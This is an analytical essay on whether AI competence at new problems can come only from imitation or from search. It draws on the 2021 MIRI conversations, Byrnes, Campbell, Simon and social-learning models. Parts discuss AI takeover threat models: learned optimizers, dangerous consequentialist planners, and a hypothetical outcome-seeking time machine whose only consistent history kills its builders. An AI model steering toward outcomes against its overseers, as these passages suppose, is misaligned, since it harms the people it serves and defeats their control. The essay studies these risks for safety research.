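# Are copying and search the only sources of competence at new problems?

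## What does it mean to say that competence is either copied or found by search?

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence disagree about where a system's abilities come from, and they may be able to use the answer to predict how the system will behave. One claim is that anything that can reliably do something difficult either copied the ability from someone who already had it or got it through search, a process that tried options and kept what worked. On this view, if nobody has solved a problem, there is nobody to copy, so the solution has to come from search.

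An apprentice who copies what a baker does with the dough learns to make the baker's bread, perhaps without knowing why the dough has to rest for an hour. Someone with no baker to watch can learn by search, changing the water, the resting time and the heat of the oven from one loaf to the next and repeating whatever made the bread rise. Most real cooks combine the two, starting from somebody's recipe and adjusting it to their own oven. The claim is compatible with such combinations, but not with a good baker whose skill came from neither copying nor search.

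### Competence, training and new problems

Competence, in this debate, is the ability to produce outputs that achieve a given result reliably and across varied conditions. In an online discussion with fellow AI safety researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of a person who gets food in one environment and then gets food again in a quite different one. Since the result stays the same when the starting conditions change, something inside the person must in effect be looking for movements that end in food.

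In machine learning, the thing that has or lacks competence is a model: a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. With random weights the function turns every input into noise. Training is the procedure that adjusts them. The usual method, gradient descent, works out for each weight which small change would improve the model's results on some examples, makes all those changes at once, and starts again. (Gradient descent thus keeps what works and drops what doesn't, so the line between the two sources is less clean than the bakery suggests.)

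What training produces depends on what counts as an improvement. In imitation learning, the examples record what a demonstrator did in some situation, and training makes the model more likely to do the same there. Language models are first trained this way. Their demonstrators are the people who wrote the text, and the task is to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The penalty at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token the writer used, and training lowers the total penalty. A model with only this training is called a base model.

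When a language model learns to predict text, it also learns to write it. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, describes this as a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". When the model observes that the next letter is "a", the same adjustment that makes it expect an "a" makes it write one. Watching a skateboarder, by contrast, gives a person expectations about sights and sounds, whereas skateboarding requires commands to their own muscles. Byrnes argues that people turn such observations into behaviour only when they want to.

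A model trained on human writing can learn skills as well as facts. In *Where do you get your capabilities from?* (2023), the pseudonymous writer tailcalled points out that such a model will learn that Berlin is the capital of Germany, because people say so, and also some arithmetic, because "2+2" tends to come before the right answer. Prediction amounts to copying only when the recording shows something competent, so a model that learns to predict video of waves isn't copying anyone. tailcalled describes training on recordings of the world as building a map. Other researchers call this a world model, meaning a learned representation of how the surroundings behave that can be used to predict the effects of actions.

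Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Imitation learning moves the weights along the gradient of log p(y), where y is what the demonstrator produced. In its simplest version, reinforcement learning moves them along R times the gradient of log p(y), where y is the model's own attempt and R is its score. So the methods differ in who produced y and in whether the update depends on how well y worked, which imitation learning does not check.

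The score can come from a test with a definite answer, such as whether a program runs, or from human opinion. Training on human opinion is hard to classify as either copying or search. According to tailcalled, when OpenAI trained ChatGPT, people rated several of the model's texts and training favoured the ones they liked. If a text recommended something harmful, the raters judged it by thinking about it rather than trying it out, so the competence came largely from them.

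Chatbots go through both kinds of training. Byrnes uses invented figures to estimate how much each contributes when a model has to write a difficult proof. The model's probability of success is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after learning to predict text, 1% after reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Text prediction accounts for about 156 of the 164 doublings in that probability. Byrnes concludes, as a rule of thumb, that the later stages mostly favour some patterns already in the model over others, but expects this to stop holding if reinforcement learning on checkable answers grows enough. The choice of unit also matters, because the later stages add few doublings but raise the success rate from 0.1% to 30%, which is a large difference in practice.

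Consequentialism, in this debate, means choosing outputs by the outcomes they lead to, and is unrelated to the ethical theory of that name. A commenter on the September 2021 log traced the usage to a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, which illustrates the idea with an experiment. An experimenter locks food in a transparent box, locks the key to that box in a second transparent box, and so on through five boxes. Another series of five boxes leads to no food. A chimpanzee then chooses between the two starting keys. Chimpanzees can learn to choose correctly, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence that they can reason backwards from a goal to an action.

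A problem is new when no solution to it exists for anyone to copy. Methods and partial solutions may still exist, so newness comes in degrees. Nobody has written down the product of most pairs of twenty-digit numbers, but the multiplication method that schools teach will produce it. Yudkowsky proposed a much newer problem when he and Ngo resumed their debate, which was to get an AI to build a tiny system that can make two strawberries identical down to the level of cells and put them on a plate. He thought the hard part would be something like inventing an entire engineering discipline without detailed simulations that take little compute. The claim that competence is either copied or found by search is interesting mainly for problems closer to this one, where a copied method might or might not be enough.

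### The conversations of late 2021

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, hosted these exchanges on the chat service Discord and published the logs as a series, the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Those who joined in included Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky, Carl Shulman and Jaan Tallinn. In the last log, Yudkowsky talks with Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field.

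Yudkowsky and Ngo were arguing about how hard it will be to align advanced AI, or make it pursue what its makers intend. Yudkowsky expected the first builders of a very capable system to have between three months and two years before others caught up. In that time, they would have to use the system to do something big enough to stop everyone else from destroying the world with theirs. Ngo suggested that this might be alignment research, done faster than people can do it.

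That made it urgent to know what sort of system could do such research. Ngo hoped for one that understands the world much better than people do but is much less agentic. He suggested that systems trained mainly to make predictions would by default lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals. He saw some evidence for this in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. He said he would have been less hopeful if language models had learned to reason only after reinforcement learning in complex environments.

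Yudkowsky granted less of this than Ngo wanted. He described GPT-3 as an interaction between "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns" and suspected that making such models bigger would not lead to general intelligence. He thought a system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising many shallow proof patterns through self-play and then searching very deeply, without understanding mathematics as people do. Science seemed harder to him, because a scientist has to come up with hypotheses about the real world and then look for an experiment whose results would tell them apart, which is already a search for an action with particular consequences.

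The source of competence therefore matters a good deal. If prediction is enough for new science, a laboratory could have the science without a system that steers towards outcomes, but if new science requires search, such a system may well arrive with it.

Despite his reputation as the optimist, Shah declared his "violent agreement" with Yudkowsky's view that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* contains this statement in Shah's draft summary of the debate, which the two went through line by line. Shah saw promise in some of Ngo's proposals, such as a system that states plans without executing them, and expected them to raise the level of intelligence at which things go fatally wrong, possibly by enough. He also thought that the reasoning might be aimed at a tolerable goal without much effort, and that people would coordinate to avoid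 some of the riskiest systems.

The underlying disagreement was about how systems would progress from shallow heuristics to real planning. Shah expected the heuristics to become less shallow gradually, and understood Yudkowsky to expect a sharper break between a collection of heuristics and real planning. Soares thought much of Ngo's hope rested on an intermediate period in which systems would be half-capable and people could learn alignment by practising it. Yudkowsky didn't expect such a period to last, but conceded that he would have no right to complain if it did.

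### Where the two-way form comes from

In a note at the head of the first log, Yudkowsky asked that nobody report anything in it as his main idea or key point, and suggested "Eliezer replied that" as a safer wording. He wrote the note on 6 November 2021, the same day that Shah emailed a draft summary containing the phrase "main argument". He made the same objection to Shah by email, explaining that he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions and would have emphasized different things if asked different questions.

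His replies contain the parts of the two-way claim. In response to the idea of saving the world with text prediction alone, he said this means trying to get fully general abilities by predicting text about deep reasoning, which "doesn't actually help". He attributed a cat's skill at catching mice to many small adjustments that earlier successes and failures had left throughout its brain. In the second debate with Ngo, he argued that optimising a complicated process hard enough for outcomes produces a mind that chooses actions by their predicted outcomes, and he gave human beings as the example.

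No one in those two logs, or in the one with Shah, combines these claims into an either/or, so the two-way form is a reconstruction. It is also somewhat stronger than the replies it is based on, because "only two sources" sounds more like a law, while Yudkowsky kept speaking of defaults. He told Ngo, "Very very little is universally necessary over the design space", and his prediction was about the first systems that present technology is likely to produce.

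A 2023 post by tailcalled states this claim most plainly. (Byrnes is the source for the attribution and date.) tailcalled reviews the known ways of giving a system capabilities and finds that each seems either to take them from elsewhere, as imitation learning does, or to be consequentialism. tailcalled expects imitation to reach slightly above human level, because one model can learn from the best people in every field, but doubts that it can produce anything truly novel.

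Tailcalled's first category, competence that comes from "elsewhere", is broader than copying in the strict sense, which means reproducing the behaviour of an agent that already has the ability. The post also covers ordinary programming, in which a programmer notices a recurring task and writes a solution to it. The program's ability came from the programmer, and so from elsewhere, but the program doesn't reproduce anything the programmer was seen doing. Tailcalled's statement is also a survey of known cases, hedged with "seem" on both sides, and a single clear case that fits neither category would be enough to refute it.

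Byrnes gives a tighter version in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). The example is an AI that founds and runs innovative companies for years, or invents new scientific paradigms on its own. Random actions would almost never achieve this, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones. Byrnes claims that there are "really only two answers that work in practice": consequentialism and imitative learning from humans. The list no longer includes the programmer, and the words "in practice" leave open whether a third answer is possible in principle.

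tailcalled, for all the hedging, ends on a thesis bolder than either version, that "the root of all capabilities is consequentialism". On that view copying only passes an ability along, and the ability itself began with a search somewhere upstream.

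## Why think there are only two sources?

The argument for the two-way claim starts from how rare good outputs are. In numbered steps, it goes like this:

1. For a hard problem, the outputs that solve it are a tiny share of the outputs a system could produce.
2. If a system reliably produces outputs from that tiny share, something must explain how.
3. The explanation is contact either with an agent that already produces such outputs, or with the results of trying outputs out.
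4. When the problem is new, no agent already produces such outputs.
5. So the solution to a new problem came from trying outputs out, which is to say from search.

Few people would dispute steps 1 and 2. An untrained model has almost no chance of writing a difficult proof by accident (Byrnes's invented figure was 10⁻⁵⁰), and if it wrote several, nobody would put that down to luck. The argument depends mostly on step 3, which claims that a list of explanations is complete and would be false if even one were missing. Step 4 is true by the definition of a new problem, but having nobody to copy the solution from is different from having nothing useful to copy. The conclusion follows only if that difference doesn't matter.

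### A lock with twenty dials

Suppose a lock has 20 dials with ten digits each, and only one code opens it. There are 10²⁰ possible codes, so a random guess has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of being right. A thief who knows nothing about the code needs about 66 bits of information (log₂ 10²⁰) to identify it, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the remaining possibilities.

A thief who watches the owner open the lock gets all 66 bits at once, and doesn't need to understand anything about locks.

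A thief who can't watch anyone open the lock has to get information about the code from the lock itself. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, each takes at most ten tries, so all 20 dials take at most 200 tries, and about 110 on average. But if the only feedback is whether the lock opens, a failed try rules out just one of the 10²⁰ codes, which gives the thief about 10⁻²⁰ of a bit. At one try per second, finding the code would take 1.6 trillion years on average, more than a hundred times the age of the universe.

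This is a variant of an example in Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon, who studied problem solving in people and computers, imagined a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. That safe also has 10²⁰ possible codes, but with clicks it takes about 500 tries on average to open rather than 110, because there are fewer clicks and each takes more tries to reach. So the difficulty of a search depends on how much of the answer each try reveals, as well as on how rare the right answer is.

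Simon thought that human problem solving involves "nothing more than varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity", and asked where the selectivity comes from. One source was trying a path and noting what happened. The other was previous experience with a similar problem, which lets the solver go straight to a path that worked before. He took reproduction to be the closest equivalent of previous experience in evolution, and remarked that copying a cell takes exactly as much information as producing the first one did. Likewise, the thief ends up with the same 66 bits whether they come from the lock's owner or from the clicks.

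This is close to the two-way claim, but Simon's "previous experience" can be the solver's own, with no demonstrator. He also wrote that the more difficult and novel a problem is, the more trial and error it is likely to take, which makes step 5 a tendency rather than a law.

The lock also shows why step 4 shouldn't be treated as all or nothing. Suppose the thief glimpses 18 of the 20 digits over the owner's shoulder. That provides about 60 bits and leaves 100 codes, which the thief can try in a couple of minutes without any clicks. The solution then comes from both copying, which makes the search feasible, and search, which supplies the last 7 bits. Most new problems that people solve are probably more like this than like the lock with no owner. A thief who knew how the manufacturer generates its codes might also calculate the missing digits, and that kind of case puts step 3 in doubt.

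### Why not a book of rules?

Copying would work on more new problems if the copier learned rules instead of answers, because a rule can apply to a situation that no demonstrator faced. In the first of his debates with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that something like deontology, or acting on rules, might be a fairly natural way for minds to operate. Yudkowsky replied by asking why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer.

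In the log of Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky argued that reality is a complicated function from actions to outcomes, so even a simple goal can require complicated actions, and different ones when circumstances change. The hunter-gatherer looks at the circumstances and works out what to do. Someone who writes regulations doesn't trust the bureaucrat to do this honestly, so they do the reasoning in advance and write down the results as rules of the form "if you observe this, do that". Yudkowsky thought that a rulebook as effective as a planner would need a physically unmanageable number of such rules, even if some nonhuman mind had the memory to learn them all.

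Some arithmetic makes this plausible. If 100 yes-or-no facts bear on what to do in a situation, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible situations, which is too many for any book to give a rule for each.

But rules don't have to be that specific. The school method of multiplication fits on a page. "Turn each dial until it clicks, then go on to the next" is even shorter, and it opens every lock whose dials click. Yudkowsky's argument works well against a list of answers but much less well against a compact method. The rule for the lock is an instruction to search, though, while the one for multiplication isn't. So a rulebook for a new problem could be short either because the problem has a method like multiplication or because the rules tell the reader to try things. The argument from size doesn't show which to expect.

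Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky about the complexity of the world and called his own original claim far too general. He had been more interested in whether a mind could have a rule-like concept such as obedience among its high-level goals. Jaan Tallinn, commenting the next day, argued that rule-followers are easier to reason about and therefore easier to trust, and that people accept a "competence tax" in exchange. Being easier to trust explains why bureaucracies exist, but it doesn't make them any better at getting food.

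The rulebook argument is about how large a rulebook would have to be, whereas step 3 is about where competence comes from. Yudkowsky's regulator connects the two. The regulator has to think about consequences to write the rules, so the competence of even a working rulebook would come from somebody's search.

### Campbell's blind variation

The psychologist Donald Campbell had generalized this idea into a theory in a 1960 paper on what he called blind variation and selective retention. The process needs ways to produce variants, select among them consistently, and preserve the ones selected. In natural selection, the standard example, mutation produces the variants, survival selects among them, and heredity preserves them. Campbell claimed that such a process is fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge" and to every increase in the fit between a system and its environment. Cziko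 quotes this passage in *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of the book *Without Miracles*, and applies the theory to antibodies, brain development, culture and science.

Campbell argued that every shortcut past trial and error stores the results of earlier trial and error. This was his reply to the obvious objection that people don't solve problems by fumbling about. A cook whose bread won't rise, for example, changes the yeast before changing the colour of the bowl. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, an essay that follows Campbell, explains that someone tackling a practical problem has expectations about what will work, but got them from earlier successes and failures. Yudkowsky's mouse-catching cat relies on stored results of the same kind. Campbell also thought that people often run their trials in their heads rather than in the world. *The Development and Functioning of Thought*,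 another chapter of Cziko's book, calls this "substitute trial and error".

Campbell's reply defends the theory but weakens the argument about AI. If stored shortcuts are enough to solve a new problem, then the search behind the solution may have happened long ago, in another agent, on other problems. Step 5 would still be true in the sense that a search happened somewhere in the solution's history. But someone who wants to know whether a system will steer towards outcomes needs to know whether that system itself searches, and a search by its distant ancestors doesn't show whether it does.

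Critics have mostly objected to the word "blind". Campbell used it to mean that the thinker produces a variant without already knowing that it will work, not that every variant is equally likely. Two years after Campbell's paper, Simon wrote that the trial and error involved in proving a theorem is "not completely random or blind" but highly selective. A mathematician's guesses are far better than chance, but they can still be blind in Campbell's sense, because the mathematician doesn't yet know whether they will work.

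Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, argued that the dispute had lasted more than fifty years because neither side had defined "blindness" and "creativity". He proposed describing each idea by how likely it was to come to mind, how useful it turned out to be, and how much the thinker knew about its usefulness beforehand. This makes blindness a matter of degree. The mathematician's hunch is partly sighted, and an idea the thinker already knows to be right is fully sighted. Simonton concluded that more sighted ideas are less creative.

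Clarifying the word in this way may make the thesis true by definition. Campbell wrote that increasing knowledge means going beyond existing knowledge, and that this "of necessity" involves fumbling in the dark. Cziko admits that a thesis in that form can't be wrong, because anything the thinker could already see wouldn't count as an increase. Cziko also quotes a defence of the bolder version, that variation and selection lie behind all gains in knowledge. This version rules out the view, held by many philosophers in the English-speaking tradition, that people acquire knowledge by passively absorbing associations from experience.

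It may exclude too much. One of Cziko's counterexamples is a locksmith who puts a blank key into a lock and cuts it where the inside of the lock has left marks. The marks show where to cut, so the locksmith doesn't need to make a batch of keys and keep the one that fits. One could reply that putting the blank in was a try, and that the marks were feedback of the clicking kind. Cziko also thinks that backpropagation, the calculation behind gradient descent in neural networks, works by instruction rather than selection. It computes each change to the weights directly, without generating variants. Yet *Where do you get your capabilities from?* lists gradient descent as a form of consequentialism. So two writers who both want to trace competence to trying things out disagree about whether the main method of training AI is an example of it.

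Cziko thinks Campbell goes too far if he means that every mechanism that produces fit must work by selection now, but that any mechanism that doesn't must itself exist because of earlier selection. Campbell also used milder language in a paper with Mark Bickhard. *Variations in Variation and Selection* describes variation and selection as the explanation "most suited" to cases of fit, which doesn't rule out other explanations.

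### What the no free lunch theorems prove

tailcalled has a theoretical argument for step 3 as well as a survey of known cases. It appeals to the no free lunch theorems, from which tailcalled concludes that a capability is a matter of fit with an environment. A system can develop one only by taking in information about that environment, so consequentialism "seems required".

The best-known version of the theorems is a 1997 result by David Wolpert and William Macready. It concerns a finite set of options, each with a score that the searcher doesn't know. A search method tries options one at a time without repeats, and may use the scores it has seen to choose the next one. Wolpert and Macready proved that all search methods do equally well after the same number of tries, when results are averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to the options, with each way counted equally.

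With three options that each score 0 or 1, for example, there are eight ways to assign the scores. Whichever option a method tries first, it finds a 1 in four of the eight. In the other four, whichever option it tries next is a 1 in two. So every method finds a 1 within two tries in six of the eight cases. No method can do better, because one option's score gives no information about the others.

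The same is true of the lock without clicks. If every code is equally likely, all orders of trying the codes take the same number of tries on average. Clicks help because each one gives information about codes the thief hasn't tried.

tailcalled is right that competence depends on fit. A method that beats guessing on some problems must do worse than guessing on others, if every conceivable problem counts. But the average is dominated by problems in which the scores follow no pattern at all, and the world isn't like that. Two loaves baked at nearly the same temperature come out much alike. In another of Cziko's examples, a grower adds fertilizer until the crop yield begins to drop, and so finds a good amount without testing every possible amount. A method that assumes this sort of regularity can do better than its rivals on practically every problem anyone meets, and its failures are all on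 problems that nobody has. The theorems leave plenty of room for one method, or one model, to be good at a great many things, including new ones.

The no-free-lunch theorems also don't favour search over other sources of competence. Averaged over all possible problems, a method that moves towards high scores does no better than one that moves towards low scores, so search depends on the world having structure just as much as the other sources do.

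The remaining part of the argument is that information about the environment has to get into the system somehow. Trying things out is one way, but tailcalled's own survey includes others, such as ordinary programming and predicting recordings of the world. Step 3 was supposed to answer whether a system can turn such information into a solution without trying anything, but neither answer follows from the theorems.

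### Where copied competence starts

There is a more modest argument, which aims only to show that copying can't be the whole story. If the thief copied the owner, and the owner copied a previous owner, then at some point somebody must have known the code without copying it. (Locks are a slightly odd example, because the first owner may simply have chosen the code. Nobody chose which mushrooms are poisonous.)

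The anthropologist Alan Rogers worked out the consequences for a whole population in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988). He invented a species called the snerdwump, which lives in an environment with two possible states, and a different behaviour suits each state. A snerdwump has fitness w + b if its behaviour suits the current state and w − b if it doesn't. In each generation, something disturbs the environment with probability u, after which the two states are equally likely.

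Some snerdwumps learn individually. They always find out the current state, but it costs them a fraction c of the benefit b, so their fitness is w + b(1 − c). The others copy a random member of the previous generation, at no cost. That individual may itself have copied, but if one follows the chain back far enough, it ends at a snerdwump who learned individually. If a share p of the population copies, the probability that this happened exactly t generations ago is pᵗ⁻¹(1 − p). The copied behaviour is still known to be right if nothing has disturbed the environment since, which has probability (1 − u)ᵗ. If something has, the behaviour is no better than a guess and is worth nothing on average. Adding up over all values of t gives the fitness of a copier:

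w + b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

Rogers drew the curves for w = b = 1, c = 0.9 and u = 0.8. Individual learners then have a fitness of 1.1 whatever the others do. A copier surrounded by individual learners has a fitness of 1.2, because it gets fairly fresh information without doing the learning itself. If everyone copies, the information goes out of date and fitness falls to 1.0, the same as for guessing. Natural selection therefore spreads copying until about 56% of the population copies, at which point copiers and individual learners both have a fitness of 1.1. Everyone would have had the same fitness if copying had never evolved, a result now known as Rogers's paradox.

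The model shows that copying depends on information from another source, but it doesn't show that this source has to be search. Rogers illustrates individual learning with rats that try unfamiliar foods and sometimes poison themselves. In the equations, however, an individual learner just loses some fitness and finds out the state of the environment. The equations would be the same if the learner had looked around or worked the answer out.

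Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added an AI system to a version of this model with 1,000 agents. The AI copies everyone at once, so after each round its chance of having the right behaviour equals the population's average, and agents can consult it without penalty. The population still ended up no better adapted than one made up entirely of individual learners. Making the penalty for consulting the AI smaller relative to that for copying another agent didn't change this. Collins and colleagues stress that their AI is simple, which matters here because a system that only matches the average can't do better than the people it copied.

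In other models, copying can raise a population's fitness. According to *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, it does so only if it makes individual learning less burdensome or more accurate, as happens when agents copy first and learn for themselves only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. In *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning*, selective copying can make a population's shared knowledge more accurate than individual learning, but Rogers's paradox returns once that accuracy reaches a ceiling.

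*Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) reports a tournament in which anyone could submit a strategy, with a €10,000 prize for the winner. The tournament was used because a theorist can analyse only a few simple strategies at a time. The 104 entries competed in a simulated world of 100 possible behaviours, with payoffs that changed over time. In each round an agent could make one of three moves. Innovate revealed the payoff of a random behaviour that the agent didn't know. Observe showed, with some errors, what another agent was doing and the payoff it received. Exploit used a behaviour the agent already knew, and was the only move that produced a payoff. Agents died at random, and those with higher average payoffs were more likely to leave offspring that used the same strategy.

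The winning strategy, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing, and so did the runner-up, although most existing theory had predicted that a mixture of innovating and observing would do best. They did well even though observing took one round, the same as innovating, and 53% of observations in the first stage added nothing to the agent's repertoire, mostly because the agent already knew the behaviour it saw. When Rendell and colleagues rewrote discountmachine so that it learned only by innovating, it finished last among the ten finalists. In contests between the two versions, the innovating version could establish itself only when payoffs had at least a 50% chance of changing each round.

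Copying worked so well because an agent that knew several behaviours generally used the best of them. A copier therefore learned a behaviour that another agent had already selected, while an innovator learned a random one. When Rendell and colleagues removed this selection from the simulation, copiers did badly.

The winners also depended on agents with other strategies. Laland, one of the organisers, told Science News that the successful copiers were "effectively kind of parasitic". When every agent in a population used the same strategy, the strategies that had done best in the tournament tended to have the lowest average payoffs. These results suggest that copying is a very good way to get competence that already exists but a poor way to keep a population supplied with it.

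Still, three of the top four strategies learned only or almost only by observing, and populations of them could do reasonably well on their own as long as copying was imperfect. In the first stage, an observer had a 5% chance of picking up a random behaviour by mistake. Most such mistakes were presumably useless, but agents kept using the ones with high payoffs, and others copied them. When Rendell and colleagues set the error rate to zero, populations of pure copiers could no longer maintain high payoffs. This illustrates Campbell's idea very well, because the mistakes were blind variation and the preference for high payoffs was selective retention, in agents whose strategy was only to copy. It is weaker evidence for step 3, because the rules of the tournament let agents learn only by observing or innovating.

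## What counts as search?

In the social-learning tournament, populations of copiers kept their payoffs up because useful mistakes spread, although no agent's strategy was to look for anything new. Whether such a population searched depends on the definition of search, and people who debate whether copying and search are the only sources of competence at new problems use at least four. The strictest requires a system to produce candidates and compare them. The loosest covers anything that reaches the same result from many starting points, even if it has never compared anything.

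### Producing and testing candidates

The strict definition of search comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, AI researchers who had written some of the first problem-solving programs. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they wrote that stating a problem means supplying a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces possible solutions. Solving it means generating possible solutions until one passes the test. The thief at the twenty-dial lock generates combinations by turning the dials and tests each one by checking whether the lock opens.

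One of Newell and Simon's examples was a simple equation, such as 5x + 3 = 2x + 15. A person could substitute one number after another until the two sides matched. Someone who knows algebra subtracts 2x from both sides, subtracts 3, divides by 3 and gets x = 4 without a wrong step. Newell and Simon still called this search, because each line modifies the previous one to bring it closer to the form "x = a number". They said there are no wrong steps because the generator already contains part of the test, so it never produces most of the expressions that would fail.

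That makes even the strict definition looser than it looks. If a search can consist of one correct candidate per step, then following a recipe is also a search. Yet in the same paper Newell and Simon wrote that a system that knows enough goes straight to its goal, and faces a large search only when its knowledge runs out, which seems to treat knowing what to do as the opposite of searching. The narrow sense of search avoids this ambiguity because it requires the system to generate several candidates, score them and pick one while working on the problem, which the algebra student doesn't do.

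Safety researchers care about the narrow sense for a practical reason. Evan Hubinger, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), defined an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible plans, strategies or actions according to some objective. When a system picks one option out of a huge number, its criterion strongly affects the result, so its makers need that criterion to be the one they wanted. An engineer could also, in principle, find this kind of search by looking inside the system. But the narrow sense is hard to stick to. Ivan Vendrov, who had argued that training doesn't favour internal search, told Ramana Kumar that Hubinger had used a broader definition in another post, something closer to a general problem-solving algorithm.

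### Steering without a list

A heat-seeking missile can reach its target without comparing flight paths. Its sensors detect where the heat is and its fins correct the course, over and over, until it hits something. The missile is a main example in Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), which argues that people use "optimization" for two different processes, selection and control. A selection process can try any option in its space and get a score for it, and only the final choice matters. Demski's standard example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly alters a candidate solution and ends up with a good one. A control process gets a single run. The missile flies one path, and the alternatives exist only in someone's description of it. It can't go back and try another flight, and every correction affects which corrections are possible later.

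Demski's first example is a bottle cap, which has no sensors and nothing to move. A thermostat has a sensor, a heater and a rule for correcting deviations. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat, and achieves complicated things without any apparent representation of a target. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is, but Demski guesses that it calculates its course from formulas. A chess program is also a controller, since every move counts in the real game, but it chooses each move by examining very many possible ones.

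*Risks from Learned Optimization*, the paper whose definition Hubinger was explaining, counts only the chess program as an optimizer. The paper says that people have optimized the bottle cap, but that this doesn't make the cap an optimizer. Demski thinks that things start to look like agents somewhere before the chess program, and that a plant-like system could do serious harm without ever comparing plans.

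The line between selection and control is hard to draw. Engineers put searches inside controllers and use searches to design controllers, and a good search algorithm has to control its own search well, because evaluating each candidate takes computing time. Demski considered defining the difference by how good the feedback is, by whether earlier choices affect later ones, and by whether only the end result counts, but found awkward cases for each. Evolution is obviously selection, for example, but it can't go through many bad generations on the way to a good one. *Selection vs Control* ends with Demski still "somewhat confused", but suggesting that these may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

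Controllers are hard to fit into the claim that competence at new problems comes only from copying or search. A missile that hits a dodging aircraft has flown a path that nobody flew before, so it can't have copied the path, and it didn't compare that path with others. Engineers may well have done the searching when they designed the missile, but the original question was about what the missile does, not where it came from.

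### The cat and the visual cortex

Ngo and Yudkowsky ran into the same difficulty with animals. Ngo offered the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, as an example of impressive cognition that recognises patterns without searching for anything. Yudkowsky agreed, but said it was no coincidence that no animal is all visual cortex. Other parts of a cat's brain, he said, have to find movements that will catch the mouse.

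Ngo suggested that most of the consequentialism happens between the visual cortex and the motor cortex, which commands movement. Yudkowsky said the whole cat, from eyes to limbs, does the searching, but he conceded that the search is hard to locate. As far as he knew, cats don't imagine plans for every kind of problem. When a cat misses a mouse, the failure adjusts small pieces of its brain in many places. On later hunts those pieces respond to what the cat sees, like lookups in a table. No single lookup compares anything, but they are all directed at catching the mouse because earlier catches and misses adjusted them.

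In the broad sense, search is a process that keeps what leads to a result and drops what doesn't. It can end before the problem at hand comes up. Yudkowsky warned that someone who inspected every neuron for consequentialism might find none and wrongly conclude that the animal had none.

He also limited the definition by saying that the visual cortex isn't part of the mouse-catching loop to the extent that missing a mouse doesn't change it. But this limit works only within one cat's lifetime. Evolution also shaped the visual cortex, and cats that couldn't see mice presumably left fewer kittens. So whether the visual cortex came from a search for ways to catch mice depends on how far back one looks.

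When Ngo summed this up as three levels of consequentialism (evolution, reinforcement learning and planning), Yudkowsky objected to the word "levels". He said evolution had produced two local rules, one that learns from success and failure and one that searches through imagined plans. He thought people do more of the explicit searching than cats do, and that this is partly why people have spaceships.

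### The time machine

Ngo then gave the example of writing a poem. He might plan only a few words ahead and consider only a couple of possibilities, yet the finished poem could be long and highly polished. He asked whether Yudkowsky drew the same distinction as Demski or also counted control, such as a footballer dribbling a ball, as search.

Yudkowsky answered by describing a mindless device, a malfunctioning time machine that produces whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips later. The idea came from an unpublished story of his, in which a time loop had to be self-consistent. The people who built the machine would never have let the loop run as it did, so the only consistent history was one in which they died. This happened without anything wanting them dead or weighing alternatives. He argued that the danger comes from a search being strong and effective, however it works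 inside. Which outputs would lead to more paperclips is a fact about the world, and it doesn't depend on whether a person, an instinct or a broken time machine produces them.

Ngo then pointed out that the visual cortex doesn't use consequences to identify what it sees, and asked why a planner couldn't come up with plans in the same way. Yudkowsky said this was like asking for water that isn't wet. In his view, "the work you're trying to do" is consequentialist, rather than the system that does it. A plan is a path through time to an outcome, so anything that produces good plans is doing consequentialist work.

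Ngo still saw a difference between a system that writes plans for situations it isn't in and an agent that pursues goals in the situation it is in. Yudkowsky granted that the idea of such a planner was coherent and that it might be somewhat safer. But he argued that anyone who gave it the real world as its hypothetical situation would have a dangerous system, with no other change. This is a good reply, but it is about the system and what else it could do, whereas a few minutes earlier he had said that the work mattered and not the system.

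### Optimization power

Yudkowsky had proposed a way to measure the strength of a search years earlier, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all the possible outcomes by preference. If there are N of them, and n are at least as good as the one that happened, then

optimization power = log₂(N / n) bits

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of getting the second-best of eight outcomes, which scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. An outcome that only one random try in a million would match scores 19.9 bits, and opening the twenty-dial lock scores 66.

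The formula has no term for candidates, trials or feedback. The thief scores the same 66 bits by trying every code, listening to the clicks or having watched the owner. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* makes a similar point with a village idiot who is told the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and then has far more optimization power than Einstein. By this measure, copying is one way to get a high score rather than an alternative to search.

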